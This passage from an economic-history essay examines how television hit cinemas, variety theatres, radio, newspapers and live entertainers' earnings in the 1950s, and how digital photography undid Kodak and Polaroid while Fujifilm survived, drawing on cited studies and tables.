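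The best British evidence comes from comparisons with places that television had not yet reached. Browning and Sorrell, whose 1954 study Scott cites, compared the areas around two new transmitters with areas that had almost no reception. They suggested that television caused perhaps three-quarters of the fall in cinema admissions in the early 1950s. The economist John Spraos also found little or no decline where there was no signal. Browning and Sorrell's estimate is close to Stuart's 80%, but it covers a period when the British decline was still small.

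British cinema admissions had already fallen by 15% between 1946 and 1950, when fewer than 400,000 homes had a television. Cinema-going had boomed because wartime and post-war shortages left people with little else to buy, and that boom was ending. The end of a similar boom probably explains part of the early American fall, while the growth of the suburbs and the rise in births explain more of it. From about 1949, television was very likely the main cause in both countries.

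### Why variety died and football did not

Television harmed some British entertainments far more than others. Variety theatres, which offered a bill of singers, comedians and other acts, suffered most.

| | 1950 | 1955 | 1960 | Half-life, 1950–1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes with television (millions) | 0.4 | 4.7 | 10.6 | |
| London variety theatres | 21 | n/a | 4 | 4 years |
| Cinema admissions (millions) | 1,396 | 1,182 | 515 | 7 years |
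| Football League attendance (millions) | 40.6 | 34.1 | 32.5 | 31 years |

Scott explains the pattern largely by how closely television could imitate each entertainment and how much preparation audiences needed to enjoy it. Anyone could enjoy a film or a variety bill, and television could show much the same thing at home. Radio could not, because it carried only sound. ITV, the commercial channel that opened in September 1955, also hired the best variety performers for shows such as *Sunday Night at the London Palladium*, and few provincial theatres could match its line-up.

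Football supporters had devoted years to their clubs, and the League refused to let television show matches regularly. Betting helped steady horse racing's finances. Dance halls grew from about four million dancers a week in 1953 to five million by the end of the decade, because teenagers had more money than before the war and wanted to meet each other away from their parents. Men aged 16 to 20 went dancing about 32 times in 1959, while men aged 35 to 44 went about once every two years.

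These reasons are sensible, but there are several of them and only a handful of entertainments to test them on. Football had loyal fans, a gambling interest and no regular broadcasts, so we can't tell from its survival which of the three protected it. Serious theatre would have been a good test of the effect of loyalty, but the government exempted much of it from entertainment tax and also subsidised it.

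The film industry largely failed to please its young customers. The share of the audience aged 16 to 24 rose from 30% in 1950 to 44% in 1961, but the Rank Organisation, which dominated both film-making and cinemas, wanted wholesome family films and disliked horror and science fiction. Scott thinks a better response would only have slowed the decline slightly.

Closures also led to further decline. Each one left some people further from a cinema, and Spraos estimated that 10% more cinemas would raise visits per head by 7.5% to 8.8%. Variety acts needed a chain of theatres to fill a year's work, so each theatre closure made the circuit less workable for the rest. Property developers would also pay well for the sites of both cinemas and theatres.

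The government tried to help by cutting the tax on cinema tickets from about 34% to 9% and adding £1 a year to the cost of a television licence. The industry spent some of the savings on refurbishment, and many people expected admissions to settle at around 600 million a year. Admissions were 601 million in 1959, after the steepest one-year fall of the decade, and dropped to 515 million in 1960.

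### The studios and the court

The American studios tried to enter television early. Paramount bought a large share of DuMont, a television manufacturer and broadcaster, in 1938, and by 1948 it owned four of the first nine American stations. MGM, Warner Bros., Disney and Twentieth Century-Fox also tried to get stations, according to Wasko's *Hollywood and Television in the 1950s*. Most of these plans failed because of the government, which was already suing the big studios for monopoly. The Communications Act of 1934 let the FCC refuse licences to companies convicted of monopolistic practices, and the freeze also blocked new applications.

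In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against the film studios in the antitrust case United States v. Paramount Pictures, and over the following decade they had to sell their theatres. Television was spreading in the same years, so writers often fail to separate its effect on the studios from the ruling's.

In Britain, where no such ruling applied, Rank went on owning both studios and cinemas through the 1950s, and audiences still collapsed. The ruling is therefore unlikely to have caused much of the American fall in attendance, but it did take away the studios' guaranteed outlets. Maltby considers it the greatest single influence on how the industry reorganised itself, and thinks the loss of audience made its effects earlier and more severe. The ruling also helped to keep American studios from owning television stations. In Britain, Rank, Associated British Cinemas and Granada Theatres all bought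 into ITV almost as soon as it opened.

With stations out of reach, the studios tried to put television in cinemas. By the end of 1952, more than 100 American theatres had installed the equipment or were installing it, and 50 of them took in more than $400,000 showing that year's Walcott–Marciano boxing match. But transmission by telephone line was expensive, the FCC refused to set aside channels, and Paramount gave up in 1953. Paramount also tried pay television, with a coin box on the set, and by 1965 had lost $3 million on a service near Toronto. Subscription television became a large business two decades later.

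The studios also held back their films from television. In 1952 Spyros Skouras, the head of Fox, complained that television "can only pay us buttons for our old films". The studios also had to placate the cinemas, some of which they owned until they finished selling their theatres. Columbia and Universal, which had no theatre chains to protect, had set up television subsidiaries by 1952. Most of the others followed after 1953, as advertising money grew and cinema takings shrank.

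RKO opened the market for old films on television in 1955 by selling its whole library. By February 1958 the studios had sold or leased about 3,700 films made before 1949, for an estimated $220 million. This was a lot of money for films that had already paid for themselves, but the deals hurt cinemas. A study for theatre owners found that old films made up a quarter of television programming in late 1957.

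New programmes became an even larger business. By the end of 1959, 78% of the networks' evening programming came from Hollywood. Television supplied 30% of Warner Bros.' revenue in 1958, 25% of Columbia's and 11% of Loew's. Disney used television to pay for a theme park. The ABC network put $500,000 into Disneyland and guaranteed loans of up to $4.5 million, in a deal that also gave the network a weekly Disney series.

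Howard Hughes, who had controlled RKO since 1948, sold it in 1955 to General Tire, which owned broadcasting stations. General Tire stopped making films there in 1957 and sold the studio lots to Desilu, the television company of Lucille Ball and Desi Arnaz. The other big studios survived the same competition from television and the same court ruling, so Hughes's erratic management probably did RKO more damage than either.

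### Radio

Television took over radio's evening audience and its stars, but the radio networks owned much of the new medium. NBC belonged to RCA, which made television sets, and CBS used its radio profits to prepare for television. In 1948 and 1949 CBS hired Jack Benny and other stars away from NBC. NBC's owners expected television soon and let them go. CBS had these performers when television took off, and it led the evening ratings for a generation. The stars were a complementary asset in Teece's sense, and they were worth as much in television as in radio.

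DuMont had no radio network behind it. The FCC also treated it and Paramount as one company and limited them to five stations between them. The freeze on new stations probably hurt DuMont more, because a fourth network had little chance of finding a free station in a city with only one or two. DuMont shut down its network on 15 September 1955. It made television sets and had entered broadcasting with television, so it counts here as a newcomer that failed.

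Radio revenue hardly fell. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (1960). The radio column excludes independent FM stations, which earned very little.

| Year | Radio revenue | Radio stations | Television revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 407 | 1,824 | 9 |
| 1953 | 475 | 2,434 | 433 |
| 1954 | 449 | 2,555 | 593 |
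| 1958 | 521 | 3,197 | 1,030 |

Television overtook radio in 1954, the only year of the decade in which radio revenue fell by more than 5%. Radio's total revenue is a little misleading, though, because 75% more stations were sharing it by 1958. Revenue per station fell by 27% in ten years, from about $223,000 to $163,000, before adjusting for inflation.

Local radio stations survived by becoming cheaper to run and more local, replacing network shows with records and local advertising. In 1960, 94% of households still had a radio, but people listened less. In Britain, radio's share of the time people spent on entertainment fell from 71% to 51% between 1948 and 1954, and radio lost more hours than cinema did.

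### Which companies survived

The table covers the eight leading film companies and the four national radio networks of 1948.

| Company | 1958 | 1963 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paramount | Independent | Independent | Sold its theatres |
| Loew's (MGM) | Independent | Independent | Split its theatres from its studio |
| Twentieth Century-Fox | Independent | Independent | Sold its theatres |
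| Warner Bros. | Independent | Independent | Sold its theatres; moved heavily into television |
| Columbia | Independent | Independent | Early maker of television programmes |
| United Artists | Independent | Independent | New managers from 1951 |
| Universal | Absorbed | Absorbed | Decca Records took control, then MCA |
| RKO | Closed | Closed | Stopped making films in 1957 |
| NBC | Independent | Independent | Part of RCA throughout |
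| CBS | Independent | Independent | Led the television ratings |
| ABC | Absorbed | Absorbed | Merged in 1953 with Paramount's former theatre chain |
| Mutual | Absorbed | Absorbed | Stayed in radio; changed owners several times |

Eight of the 12 companies were independent at both checks. At the rate for the largest British companies, two would have disappeared by 1958 and three by 1963. At the rate for all listed North American companies, six would have disappeared by 1958 and eight by 1963. The actual loss of four was therefore only a little worse than normal for large companies, even though the main product of these 12 lost most of its audience in this period.

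The oddest entry is ABC's merger with the theatre company that the court had forced Paramount to split off. The merger gave that company a television network, something Paramount had wanted for itself.

### Newspapers

Television also competed with newspapers for readers and national advertising. To measure the effect, Angelucci and colleagues collected yearly records for almost every American daily from 1944 to 1964, nearly 2,000 papers, and worked out which towns each television signal could reach. They used difference-in-differences to compare papers whose towns got television just before the freeze took hold with papers whose towns had to wait until it ended. Circulation in the two groups had followed the same path before 1948, which makes the comparison credible.

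In the 2021 revision of their paper, Angelucci and colleagues find that the arrival of television cut newspaper circulation by 3.1%, subscription prices by 3.3% and advertising rates by 2%. Most of the losses fell on evening papers, which made up most of the industry and competed with television for the same hours. Their volume of national advertising fell by 3.9%. Local advertising did not change, probably because television didn't yet carry any.

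These effects are small compared with the collapse of cinema. They may understate the total, since newspapers in towns still waiting for a television station could adjust before it arrived, and the study excludes the largest cities. The estimates also changed slightly between drafts. In the 2020 version, circulation fell by 2.8%, and the abstract published in 2024 reports the same pattern of losses.

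Surprisingly, newspapers responded by cutting local reporting, even though television in these years offered national news and almost no local news. Angelucci and colleagues coded sample issues of 102 papers from 1946 to 1955 and found that the number of stories fell by 6.6% and original local stories fell by 10.1%. National stories from the wire agencies barely changed.

Their explanation is that readers bought a newspaper as a bundle of national news, sport and local stories, and the income from the whole paid for the reporters. Once television supplied national news free, the bundle was worth less, and local reporting was the expensive part to keep. They also find that people in areas with television became less likely to split their vote between parties in presidential and congressional elections, which is consistent with their hearing less about local candidates.

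Few newspapers closed. The country had 1,772 dailies in 1950 and 1,751 in 1965, and their combined circulation rose from 53.8 million to 60.4 million. But the number of households grew faster, and the average household bought 15% fewer papers in 1965 than in 1950.

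## What television did to live entertainers' jobs and pay

The economist Felix Koenig used census answers to work out what happened to performers' jobs and pay when a television station opened nearby. The comedians, dancers and musicians who worked in local theatres and at county fairs left few other records, whereas the film companies and radio networks of 1948 left accounts and merger papers that make it fairly easy to say what became of them.

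### Rosen's superstars

Koenig was testing an idea that another economist, Sherwin Rosen, published in 1981 to explain why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. Part of the explanation is that audiences can't make up for poor quality with quantity. Koenig said in the American Economic Association's *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (2023) that two mediocre comedians are nowhere near as rewarding as one good show. The other part is that technology limits how many people one performer can reach. When that limit goes up, customers move to the best performers, whose incomes rise while everyone else's fall.

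Suppose ten towns have one comedian each. Every comedian sells 1,000 tickets a week at $1 and keeps half the money, so each earns $500 a week. One is slightly funnier than the rest, but nobody travels to another town for that. Then a weekly broadcast carries that comedian to all ten towns. In each town 3,000 people watch, many of whom never bought a ticket, and advertisers pay 40 cents a viewer, or $12,000 a week. The broadcaster pays the comedian $3,000 of that. In each of the other nine towns, 800 of the 1,000 ticket-buyers now stay at home and the local comedian's pay drops to $100 a week. All nine of those comedians find other work.

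The slightly funnier comedian now earns six times as much as before. Comedians' total earnings have fallen from $5,000 to $3,000, even though the comedy business's revenue has risen 20% and its audience has tripled.

Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, gives a formal version in which the best performers end up in the biggest venues. He assumes that talent and venue size both follow a Pareto distribution, a pattern in which a few cases are far larger than the rest. The share of entertainers who earn more than a given wage w is then:

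share above w = (c / w)^k

The lowest wage in the trade is c, which rises and falls with the price of entertainment. The exponent k gets smaller as performances become easier to scale up. A technology like television lowers k, which widens the pay gaps among top earners. It also lowers c, because the stars now serve customers who used to pay somebody else. The table shows an invented case where k falls from 2 to 1.5 and c from $1,000 a year to $500.

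| Yearly pay | Share of entertainers before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Above $2,000 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Above $10,000 | 1% | 1.1% |
| Above $100,000 | 0.01% | 0.035% |

After television arrived, the share of entertainers earning a decent living halved, the share just below stardom hardly changed, and the share at the very top more than tripled. Theories in which technology simply raises demand for skilled workers have trouble explaining this pattern, because they imply that good entertainers below the very top should have gained too.

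### Why early television was local

Today a hit show reaches a whole country at once, so no unaffected place is left for comparison. In the early years of American television, though, stations had no good way to share programmes, and filming a show off a screen and posting the reel gave a poor picture. The FCC also required each station to keep its main studio in the community it served. Most stations therefore put on live shows with local performers.

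For those performers, Koenig writes in *The rise of TV shows how technological change can lead to superstar wages* (2020), a new station was like a giant theatre that could seat the entire local population. The average live show before television drew 1,165 people, while the median station could reach about 75,000 households, according to Koenig's 2019 draft of *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*. One performer who benefited was Korla Pandit, an organist in a jewelled turban who pretended to be Indian and played several days a week on the Los Angeles station KTLA. Readers of the local TV guide voted him the local personality who most deserved national recognition.

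### The comparison

Koenig divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets, each a town or city with the area its commuters come from. He took five groups from the censuses of 1940 to 1970: actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers. For each place he calculated the share of entertainers whose wages put them in the top 1% of all American earners, which in the 1950 census took about $8,000 a year. His difference-in-differences estimate comes from an equation that, leaving out some controls, amounts to this:

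share = place + (occupation and year) + β × number of local stations

The first term accounts for lasting differences between places, such as New York having more stars than Omaha. The second accounts for national changes in an occupation in a given year. β is the extra change that came with each station. Koenig also held the denominator of the share fixed at the average number of entertainers per market. Otherwise the share of high earners would have gone up whenever low earners quit.

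Each station raised the share by about 4 percentage points, roughly doubling it from a base of about 4%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.7 to 6.6 points.

This comparison would mislead if stations opened in places where entertainers were about to do well anyway. Koenig checked for this by using trade reports to identify the places that were next in line for a station when the licensing freeze blocked their licences. If booming cities attracted both stations and well-paid entertainers, these places should also have gained top earners. They did not, before, during or after the time their stations were due to open. Doctors, engineers and managers also did not become more likely to reach the top 1% in cities that did get stations.

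The best test of television's effect came in 1956, when Ampex introduced a videotape recorder good enough to replace live broadcasts. Stations immediately ordered more than 70, and CBS was using them within the year. A show made in one city could now air everywhere. Production moved to Los Angeles and New York, helped by new cables that carried live shows between cities. By the 1970 census, entertainers in places with early television had lost their advantage, which suggests that it had come from television and not from local prosperity. The exceptions were cities naturally suited to filming, which Koenig accounts for using each place's share of American films made in 1920. Pandit tried for national fame and failed, though he was already in Los Angeles. By the 1960s he was reportedly giving piano lessons and playing at the openings of shopping malls.

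### Who gained and who lost

The gains shrank quickly below the top of the pay scale. The table combines the 2021 version, which covers the whole scale, with the 2019 draft, which gives figures for the middle.

| Place in the US wage distribution | Change in the number of entertainers |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | About +100% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | About +50%, but possibly no change |
| 90th to 95th | Small gain at most |
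| 75th to 90th | About −50% |
| 50th to 75th | Similar fall |
| 25th to 50th | Fall in 2021 version, little change in 2019 draft |
| Bottom quarter | Some increase |

This is close to what Rosen's theory predicts. Some of the performers who lost well-paid work had earned more than three-quarters of Americans did, so being good at the job gave little protection.

Television competed with live acts wherever its signal reached, including towns too far from a station for local entertainers to appear on it. Koenig therefore measured job losses by comparing places that could receive a signal with places that could not. Entertainers' employment fell by about 13% where a signal arrived, though the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from 1% to 22%. Employment did not change significantly in places where the freeze had blocked a signal.

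The 13 percent fall in jobs was much smaller than the one among theatre musicians, about half of whom lost their jobs within two years of sound film taking over. But the five occupations include athletes and others whom television could not easily replace, and sound film had already eliminated many of the most exposed jobs.

Spending followed the same pattern. In a 2019 draft, Koenig used records of more than 4,000 county fairs from 1946 to 1957 and estimated that attendance and spending fell by about 5% once people could watch television, though these estimates are noisy. Spending clearly fell on grandstand shows, which resembled television programmes, while sales of sweets and fairground rides held up. In Britain, television had likewise hurt variety theatres more than football clubs.

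Early television mostly hired people who were already successful. Koenig matched 59 stars from a 1949 television yearbook to their 1940 census records. After adjusting for age, education and sex, about 60% had been in the top tenth of earners in 1940, and fewer than 5% had been in the bottom tenth. The showbusiness paper *Variety* reported complaints that television was taking established performers instead of developing its own.

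Past pay doesn't show whether television rewarded the most talented performers, because pay measures popularity, which may have causes other than talent. The economist Moshe Adler, who sets out his disagreement with Rosen in *Stardom and Talent* (2005), has long argued that stars need not be better than their rivals. In his account, people enjoy an artist more if they already know the work and can discuss it with friends, so a small early lead in fame can grow by itself. Koenig's results are compatible with either account.

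### Stations had to compete for the stars

Larger audiences raised stars' pay only where stations had to compete to hire them. In places with a single station, the share of entertainers in the top 1% hardly changed. In places with two or more, it rose by about 9 percentage points more than in single-station places, again with a wide margin of error. Where the freeze had stopped a second station from opening, top pay followed the same pattern as in other one-station towns.

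Few cities had two or more stations during the freeze, and the 1950 census, which asked about wages in 1949, is the only one that covers local television at its height. The main result, a doubling, therefore probably rests on a couple of dozen cities in a single year. The checks make it unlikely that the effect is spurious, but its size could easily have been different elsewhere.

Even where stars did well, most of the new money went to others. The 2019 draft estimates that when a station opened, the largest audience a local star could reach grew about fourfold and that audience's dollar value roughly tripled. Stars' pay rose by about 2.2% for every 10% increase in that value.

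### Where the others went

Koenig's data are snapshots taken ten years apart. He could follow only the 59 stars individually, so the study doesn't show whether a dancer who left the stage became a teacher, took a worse-paid job or stopped working. It found little sign that entertainers moved to the cities with stations. Migration could explain at most a quarter of the gain at the top, and the best estimate is close to zero.

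Fenton and Koenig (2025), in *Labor Supply and Entertainment Innovations*, use Social Security work histories to show that the launch of a television station reduced the probability that Americans worked by around 0.3 percentage points, mainly because older people retired. The estimate covers workers in general, presumably including some performers, and the effect came from people having something to watch at home.

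It is also unclear whether entertainers' employment fell by 13% nationally. The estimate compares places with a television signal to places without one, so it misses any effect common to both. It overstates the national loss if displaced performers found work in towns without television, and understates it if those towns also lost work, perhaps because acts could no longer book enough shows for a tour. By 1969 every market had a signal, so there were no places without one left to compare.

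According to the 2019 draft, employment in performing was stable between 1940 and 1970, while jobs in bars, restaurants and other leisure businesses grew quickly. That suggests television kept the trade from growing but didn't shrink it. However, the 1970 census moved about 9,000 people from other categories into "other entertainers", roughly 40% of that group, so the national totals make the trade look healthier than it was. The census files also cap the wages they record, so Koenig's estimate that the top 1% of entertainers increased their share of the trade's income by 57% depends on an assumption about how pay was distributed above the cap.

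### Growth without the old workforce

Television's revenue grew more than a hundredfold in the decade after 1948, and most of the leading film and radio companies were still independent at the end of that decade. Viewers got better entertainment at home for very little money.

Those figures leave out local performers. Most had never worked for a network or a studio, and the theatres and fairs that hired them were too small for anyone to list as incumbents. An industry can therefore grow, and its leading companies survive, while most of the people who used to work in it lose out. Koenig's middle band of entertainers had earned more than most Americans before television. In places with a station, that band lost about half its jobs in the same years that broadcasters' revenue grew rapidly.

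## Digital photography, 1975–2012: Kodak, Polaroid, Fujifilm and the people who worked with film

Far fewer people make a living from film than before digital photography, even though many more people now take photographs. The best-known casualty of the shift to digital is the Eastman Kodak Company, which dominated amateur photography for a century and filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. By 1978 Kodak's forecasters had a good idea of when digital photography would take over, although the company has become the standard example of one that missed a new technology.

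### The long wait

Kodak sold cameras cheaply and earned its profits from film, a strategy known as the razor-and-blades model. Kodak's founder, George Eastman, cut the price of a camera from $25 in 1888 to $1 in 1900 because he reckoned that each one would use at least twenty rolls.

The model was still working in 1975, when Steve Sasson, an electrical engineer at Kodak, finished a prototype of the first portable digital camera. According to Vinokurova and Kapoor (2025) in *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*, Sasson and his manager presented the technology to senior executives several times and patented it, but Kodak did not put it on sale. The executives doubted that customers would want to look at their photographs on a television screen, and they thought the pictures too coarse and the camera too expensive. These objections remained valid for most customers for another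 twenty years.

In 1978 Kodak's forecasters expected digital photography to replace film in the 2000s, according to *Kodak’s Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022), an earlier draft of the same research. The paper doesn't explain how the forecasters arrived at the date or how confident they were, and a company of that size presumably made other forecasts that proved wrong. But the date was right, since digital cameras first outsold film cameras in 2002.

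Sony made the threat public in August 1981, when it demonstrated the Mavica, an electronic camera that stored 50 pictures on a floppy disk. The camera recorded about 280,000 pixels, while a frame of 35 mm film held the equivalent of about 10 million. Sony hoped to charge $660, but it took six years to bring the camera to market and launched it in the United States at $4,000. Canon reached the market first, in 1986, with a $2,595 camera that needed a separate $2,695 viewer to show the pictures on a screen. The most likely customers were newspapers, which could send pictures over a telephone line instead of waiting for someone to develop and deliver them.

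Ordinary buyers had little reason to switch from film to digital even in the early 1990s, as a comparison in Vinokurova and Kapoor's draft shows. With Photo CD, Kodak's compromise between the two, a shop developed the customer's film and scanned the pictures onto a disc.

| | Price of equipment | Resolution (megapixels) | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end digital camera | $10,000 | 1.3 | Built in |
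| Low-end digital camera | $900 | 0.3 | $3 for a disk of up to 50 pictures |
| Photo CD | $350–500 | 18 | $20 for a disc of up to 100 pictures |
| Film camera | Under $50 | 2–20 | Under $10 for 24 pictures |

Digital photography also depended on other products that were not ready. Some early cameras needed ten AA batteries to take 70 pictures. Home computers had too little memory for large image files, and in 1996 a Canon inkjet printer could take ten minutes to print a page-sized colour photograph. Meanwhile, US sales of 35 mm film grew about 5.6% a year, from 335 million rolls in 1985 to 718 million in 1999.

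### How fast film sales fell

The figures in this table are for the United States. Those for 35 mm rolls come from Ota's *Estimation of the demand curve in a declining market* (2019), and the rest come from *How much longer can photographic film hold on?* (2011), an Associated Press report in R&D World.

| Product | Sales at the start | Sales at the end | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film cameras | 19.7 million (2000) | 0.28 million (2009) | 1.5 years |
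| All rolls of film | 786 million (2000) | 20 million (2011, projected) | 2.1 years |
| Rolls and single-use cameras together | 948 million (2000) | 51 million (2011, projected) | 2.6 years |
| 35 mm rolls | 718 million (1999) | 186 million (2006, estimated) | 3.6 years |
| Single-use cameras | 162 million (2000) | 31 million (2011, projected) | 4.6 years |

The decline sped up. Americans bought about 186 million rolls of 35 mm film in 2006, so total film sales that year were at least that high. By 2011 total sales had fallen to 20 million rolls, which implies a half-life of at most about a year and a half. The decline of British cinemas had also sped up in the 1950s.

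Sales of film cameras fell faster than sales of film because people who already owned a film camera kept using it. Gary Thompson, a landscape photographer in Rochester, New York, told the Associated Press that people moved to digital when their old cameras broke. Single-use cameras kept selling the longest because holidaymakers still bought them at the beach.

Estimates of early digital camera sales conflict. Vinokurova and Kapoor report that annual worldwide sales did not pass one million until 1999, while Ota's data imply that Americans alone bought about 2.1 million that year. Either way, film sales began to fall while digital cameras were still fairly rare.

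Ota also estimated how the spread of digital cameras changed demand for Kodak's and Fujifilm's film between 1990 and 2002. As more Americans bought digital cameras, film sales fell at any given price, but the remaining customers became less sensitive to price, which Ota attributes to the most price-conscious buyers leaving first. The model is simple, with straight-line demand curves and only two companies, but it helps explain why Kodak's film division was still profitable when the company went bankrupt. A shrinking product can keep earning money from the customers slowest to give it up, which makes it hard for a company to abandon.

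### Polaroid and the belief in film

Polaroid, the leader in instant photography, filed for bankruptcy in October 2001, long before Kodak and a year before digital cameras outsold film cameras. According to *Polaroid*, a set of MIT teaching slides from 2009 by the lecturer Michael Davies, digital imaging made up more than 40% of the company's research spending by 1989 and 66% by 1996. But Polaroid did not launch its main digital camera, the PDC-2000, until 1996, at roughly $3,000 to $5,000. In 1997 more than 90% of its revenue still came from established products.

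The best-known explanation of Polaroid's failure is Tripsas and Gavetti's in-depth study, *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (2000), which traces it to managers' beliefs about how a photography company makes money. The managers were willing to work on new technology, but they were convinced that profit came from film and that a camera was only a way to sell it. "We make money with the film," one manager explained (quoted in Davies). A digital camera uses no film, so they saw it as a poor business however good the camera was. As a result, Polaroid's engineers could solve technical problems for years without the company settling on a product it wanted to sell.

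This fits the gap between Polaroid's research and its products well, but it is less certain that the belief caused the bankruptcy. The Christian Science Monitor's *Polaroid Waits for Research Payoff* reported in May 1993 that Polaroid's film sales had slumped for a second year. There was no mass-market digital camera then, so the instant film business was already weakening for other reasons. Polaroid was also cutting 455 jobs that year and depended on photography for 95% of its business.

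By 1998 Polaroid's managers had become less committed to the old business model. Intel (1998) reported Polaroid's announcement that it would sell a digital camera for personal computers, which another company would assemble under contract. The managers may have changed their minds too late, or a camera that anyone could assemble may have offered too little profit to save the company. It is hard to separate these explanations by studying one company.

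Almost all of Polaroid's assets went to a subsidiary of Bank One, and a new company took over the name. According to CustomerThink, a business website, the new company stopped making cameras in 2007, went bankrupt again in 2008 and ended film production in 2009.

### What Kodak tried

Many writers blame inertia for Kodak's decline too, meaning that past success left the company unable or unwilling to change. For the 2022 draft, Vinokurova and Kapoor tested this by interviewing 27 people who had helped make Kodak's decisions about digital technology, and checking their memories against annual reports, internal documents and press coverage from the time. They found little evidence of inertia and a great deal of activity.

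From the early 1980s Kodak spent a third of its research budget on digital technology. It built the first sensor with more than a million pixels in 1986. In 1991 it launched the first digital single-lens reflex camera, which combined Kodak's electronics with a Nikon body. Over the next few years it sold 974 cameras in the series at $20,000 to $25,000 each. Kodak also designed and made the QuickTake 100, which Apple sold under the Apple name from 1994. It sold 80,000 units in its first year. By 2004 Kodak was the leading seller of digital cameras in the United States.

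None of this made much money. George Fisher, Kodak's chief executive, who had come from Motorola, thought that digital photography "would come fast" and expected Kodak's digital projects to break even in 1997. They lost $440 million that year and did not break even until 2003. While it waited for digital photography to catch on, Kodak sold products that combined film with digital technology. One was the Advanced Photo System, a new film format that Kodak developed with four Japanese companies. The five companies expected to sell eight million Advanced Photo System cameras in 1997 but sold fewer than half that many.

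Kodak had also tried to depend less on photography. In 1975 it entered the office copier market with a machine so good that David Kearns, later the head of Xerox, compared its effect on his company to an atomic bomb. But Xerox had 13,500 salespeople and 24,000 service technicians, while Kodak had at most 500 salespeople and 1,400 technicians. Kodak had won more than half of the high-volume copier market by 1978, but its share was less than a fifth by 1984. EMI had lost the CAT scanner market in much the same way.

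In 1988 Kodak paid $5.1 billion for Sterling Drug, hoping to find medicines among the 500,000 chemical compounds it had accumulated from film research. The purchase raised debt from 35% of Kodak's financing to more than half. By 1991 copiers and drugs brought in more than two-fifths of Kodak's sales, but copiers barely broke even and the debt was expensive. Fisher concluded that only film generated enough cash to matter and that film couldn't support everything else. Kodak sold the drug businesses in 1994 for about $6.2 billion, a billion more than it had paid, before interest and inflation. In 1996 it sold its copier sales and service business and concentrated on photography, three years before American sales of 35 mm film peaked.

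In the mid-1990s Fisher and his finance chief looked for a company to buy Kodak. They talked to Xerox, Intel, Adobe, Hewlett-Packard and Procter & Gamble, among others, and found no buyer. They also considered buying Apple, which was then in trouble, but expected the two companies' cultures to clash.

Vinokurova and Kapoor give three reasons why this effort failed. Kodak judged every new business against the profits of film, and none was nearly as profitable. Nobody knew when customers would adopt digital cameras or how a company would earn money from them. Film also sold so well for so long that staying with it always looked like a good choice.

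Their evidence against a lazy or blind management is strong, but it doesn't rule out Tripsas and Gavetti's explanation. Kodak's managers doubted the 1975 camera partly because they feared it would reduce film sales. In 2007, after its digital cameras had disappointed, Kodak moved into inkjet printers, an idea analysts had liked because the profit margins on ink rivalled those on film. Kodak planned to charge more for printers and less for ink than its rivals, but it was still looking for something to replace film. Judging new products by film's profits is similar to believing that profits come from supplies. The people interviewed had spent an average of 24 years at Kodak, so they had reason to remember its efforts kindly, although the documents support much of what they recalled.

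The 2025 article takes a more cautious and more defensible position than the draft. It accepts that some inertia was probably present, as it is in most established companies, but argues that inertia alone can't explain the collapse.

### The illusion of resilience

The idea that film's good health misled people comes from Adner and Kapoor. They expect replacement to be very slow at first and then very fast when the new technology depends on other products that aren't ready and the old one has little room to improve. The Mack Institute's *How to Build Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a summary from the Wharton business school, calls this pattern the "illusion of resilience", in which the old product looks strong only because something else is holding its rival back.

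Digital photography could not spread widely until batteries, memory, computers and printers were good enough, which took 24 years from 1975. Worldwide sales of digital cameras were about a million in 1999, and in 2002 they overtook sales of film cameras.

Film's sales growth fits Adner and Kapoor's account badly. They expect the old product's market to stop growing during an illusion of resilience and to keep growing if its strength is real. Film sales grew by more than 5% a year until 1999, so by that test an observer in the 1990s would have concluded that film was resilient. Their evidence comes from ten generations of equipment for making computer chips, where manufacturers knew exactly what performance they wanted, and consumers buying holiday film may behave differently.

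Although the theory explains the timing well in hindsight, it would have been little help to Kodak's managers, who needed to know which year the wait would end. The 1978 forecast was right about the decade, but a company that acts ten years early loses money for ten years, as Kodak did.

### Shih's account from inside Kodak

Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's digital division from 1997 to 2003, argues in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* that the company saw digital photography coming but was in the wrong business to survive it. Colour film was extremely hard to make. Machines coated a strip of plastic 60 inches wide with up to 24 layers of chemicals as it moved at 300 feet a minute, and workers had to cut and package the film in the dark. Only Fujifilm and the European company Agfa-Gevaert could seriously compete with Kodak. Kodak's century of skill in chemistry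 did not protect it in digital cameras, because any good engineer can buy the parts and put them together, and the chips come from factories that serve many other industries.

In Tushman and Anderson's terms, digital photography destroyed Kodak's competence, whereas sound had not destroyed the film studios'. The studios also kept complementary assets that sound made more valuable. Kodak lost its complementary assets, including the loyalty of shops, many of which had made much of their profit from developing film. Customers visited three times, to buy film, drop it off and collect the prints, and usually bought something else as well. As film sales fell, shops had no reason to keep stocking Kodak's products, and many were happy to use Fujifilm's paper and chemicals.

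Factories built for huge volumes were also hard to shrink. Shih remembers when a year's sales of one type of film fell below a single production batch. Smaller batches cost more per roll, and dropping a type of film pushed its users, especially professionals, towards digital cameras. Film for cinema prints kept the factories busy until cinemas switched to digital projection.

Shih had run the digital division, so he was hardly neutral when he called the criticism of its treatment "overblown". But he also admits that Kodak's managers made a serious mistake in not fully understanding that digital photography would destroy the market for prints. The mistake mattered because Kodak later staked its recovery on people printing their digital pictures at home.

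His account suggests that no business in consumer photography was as good as the one Kodak was losing, whatever its managers believed. I find this more persuasive than the explanations based on beliefs alone, because other digital camera makers' profits fell too.

### How Fujifilm survived

Fujifilm faced the same collapse as Kodak and had many of the same skills. In 2002 it had 22% of the American film market, against Kodak's 63%, and it spent a similar share of its sales on research. Its film sales in the United States were still rising that year, three years after Kodak's had begun to fall. It survived by using what it knew about organic chemistry and about coating thin layers at high speed to make other products, including medicines and cosmetics.

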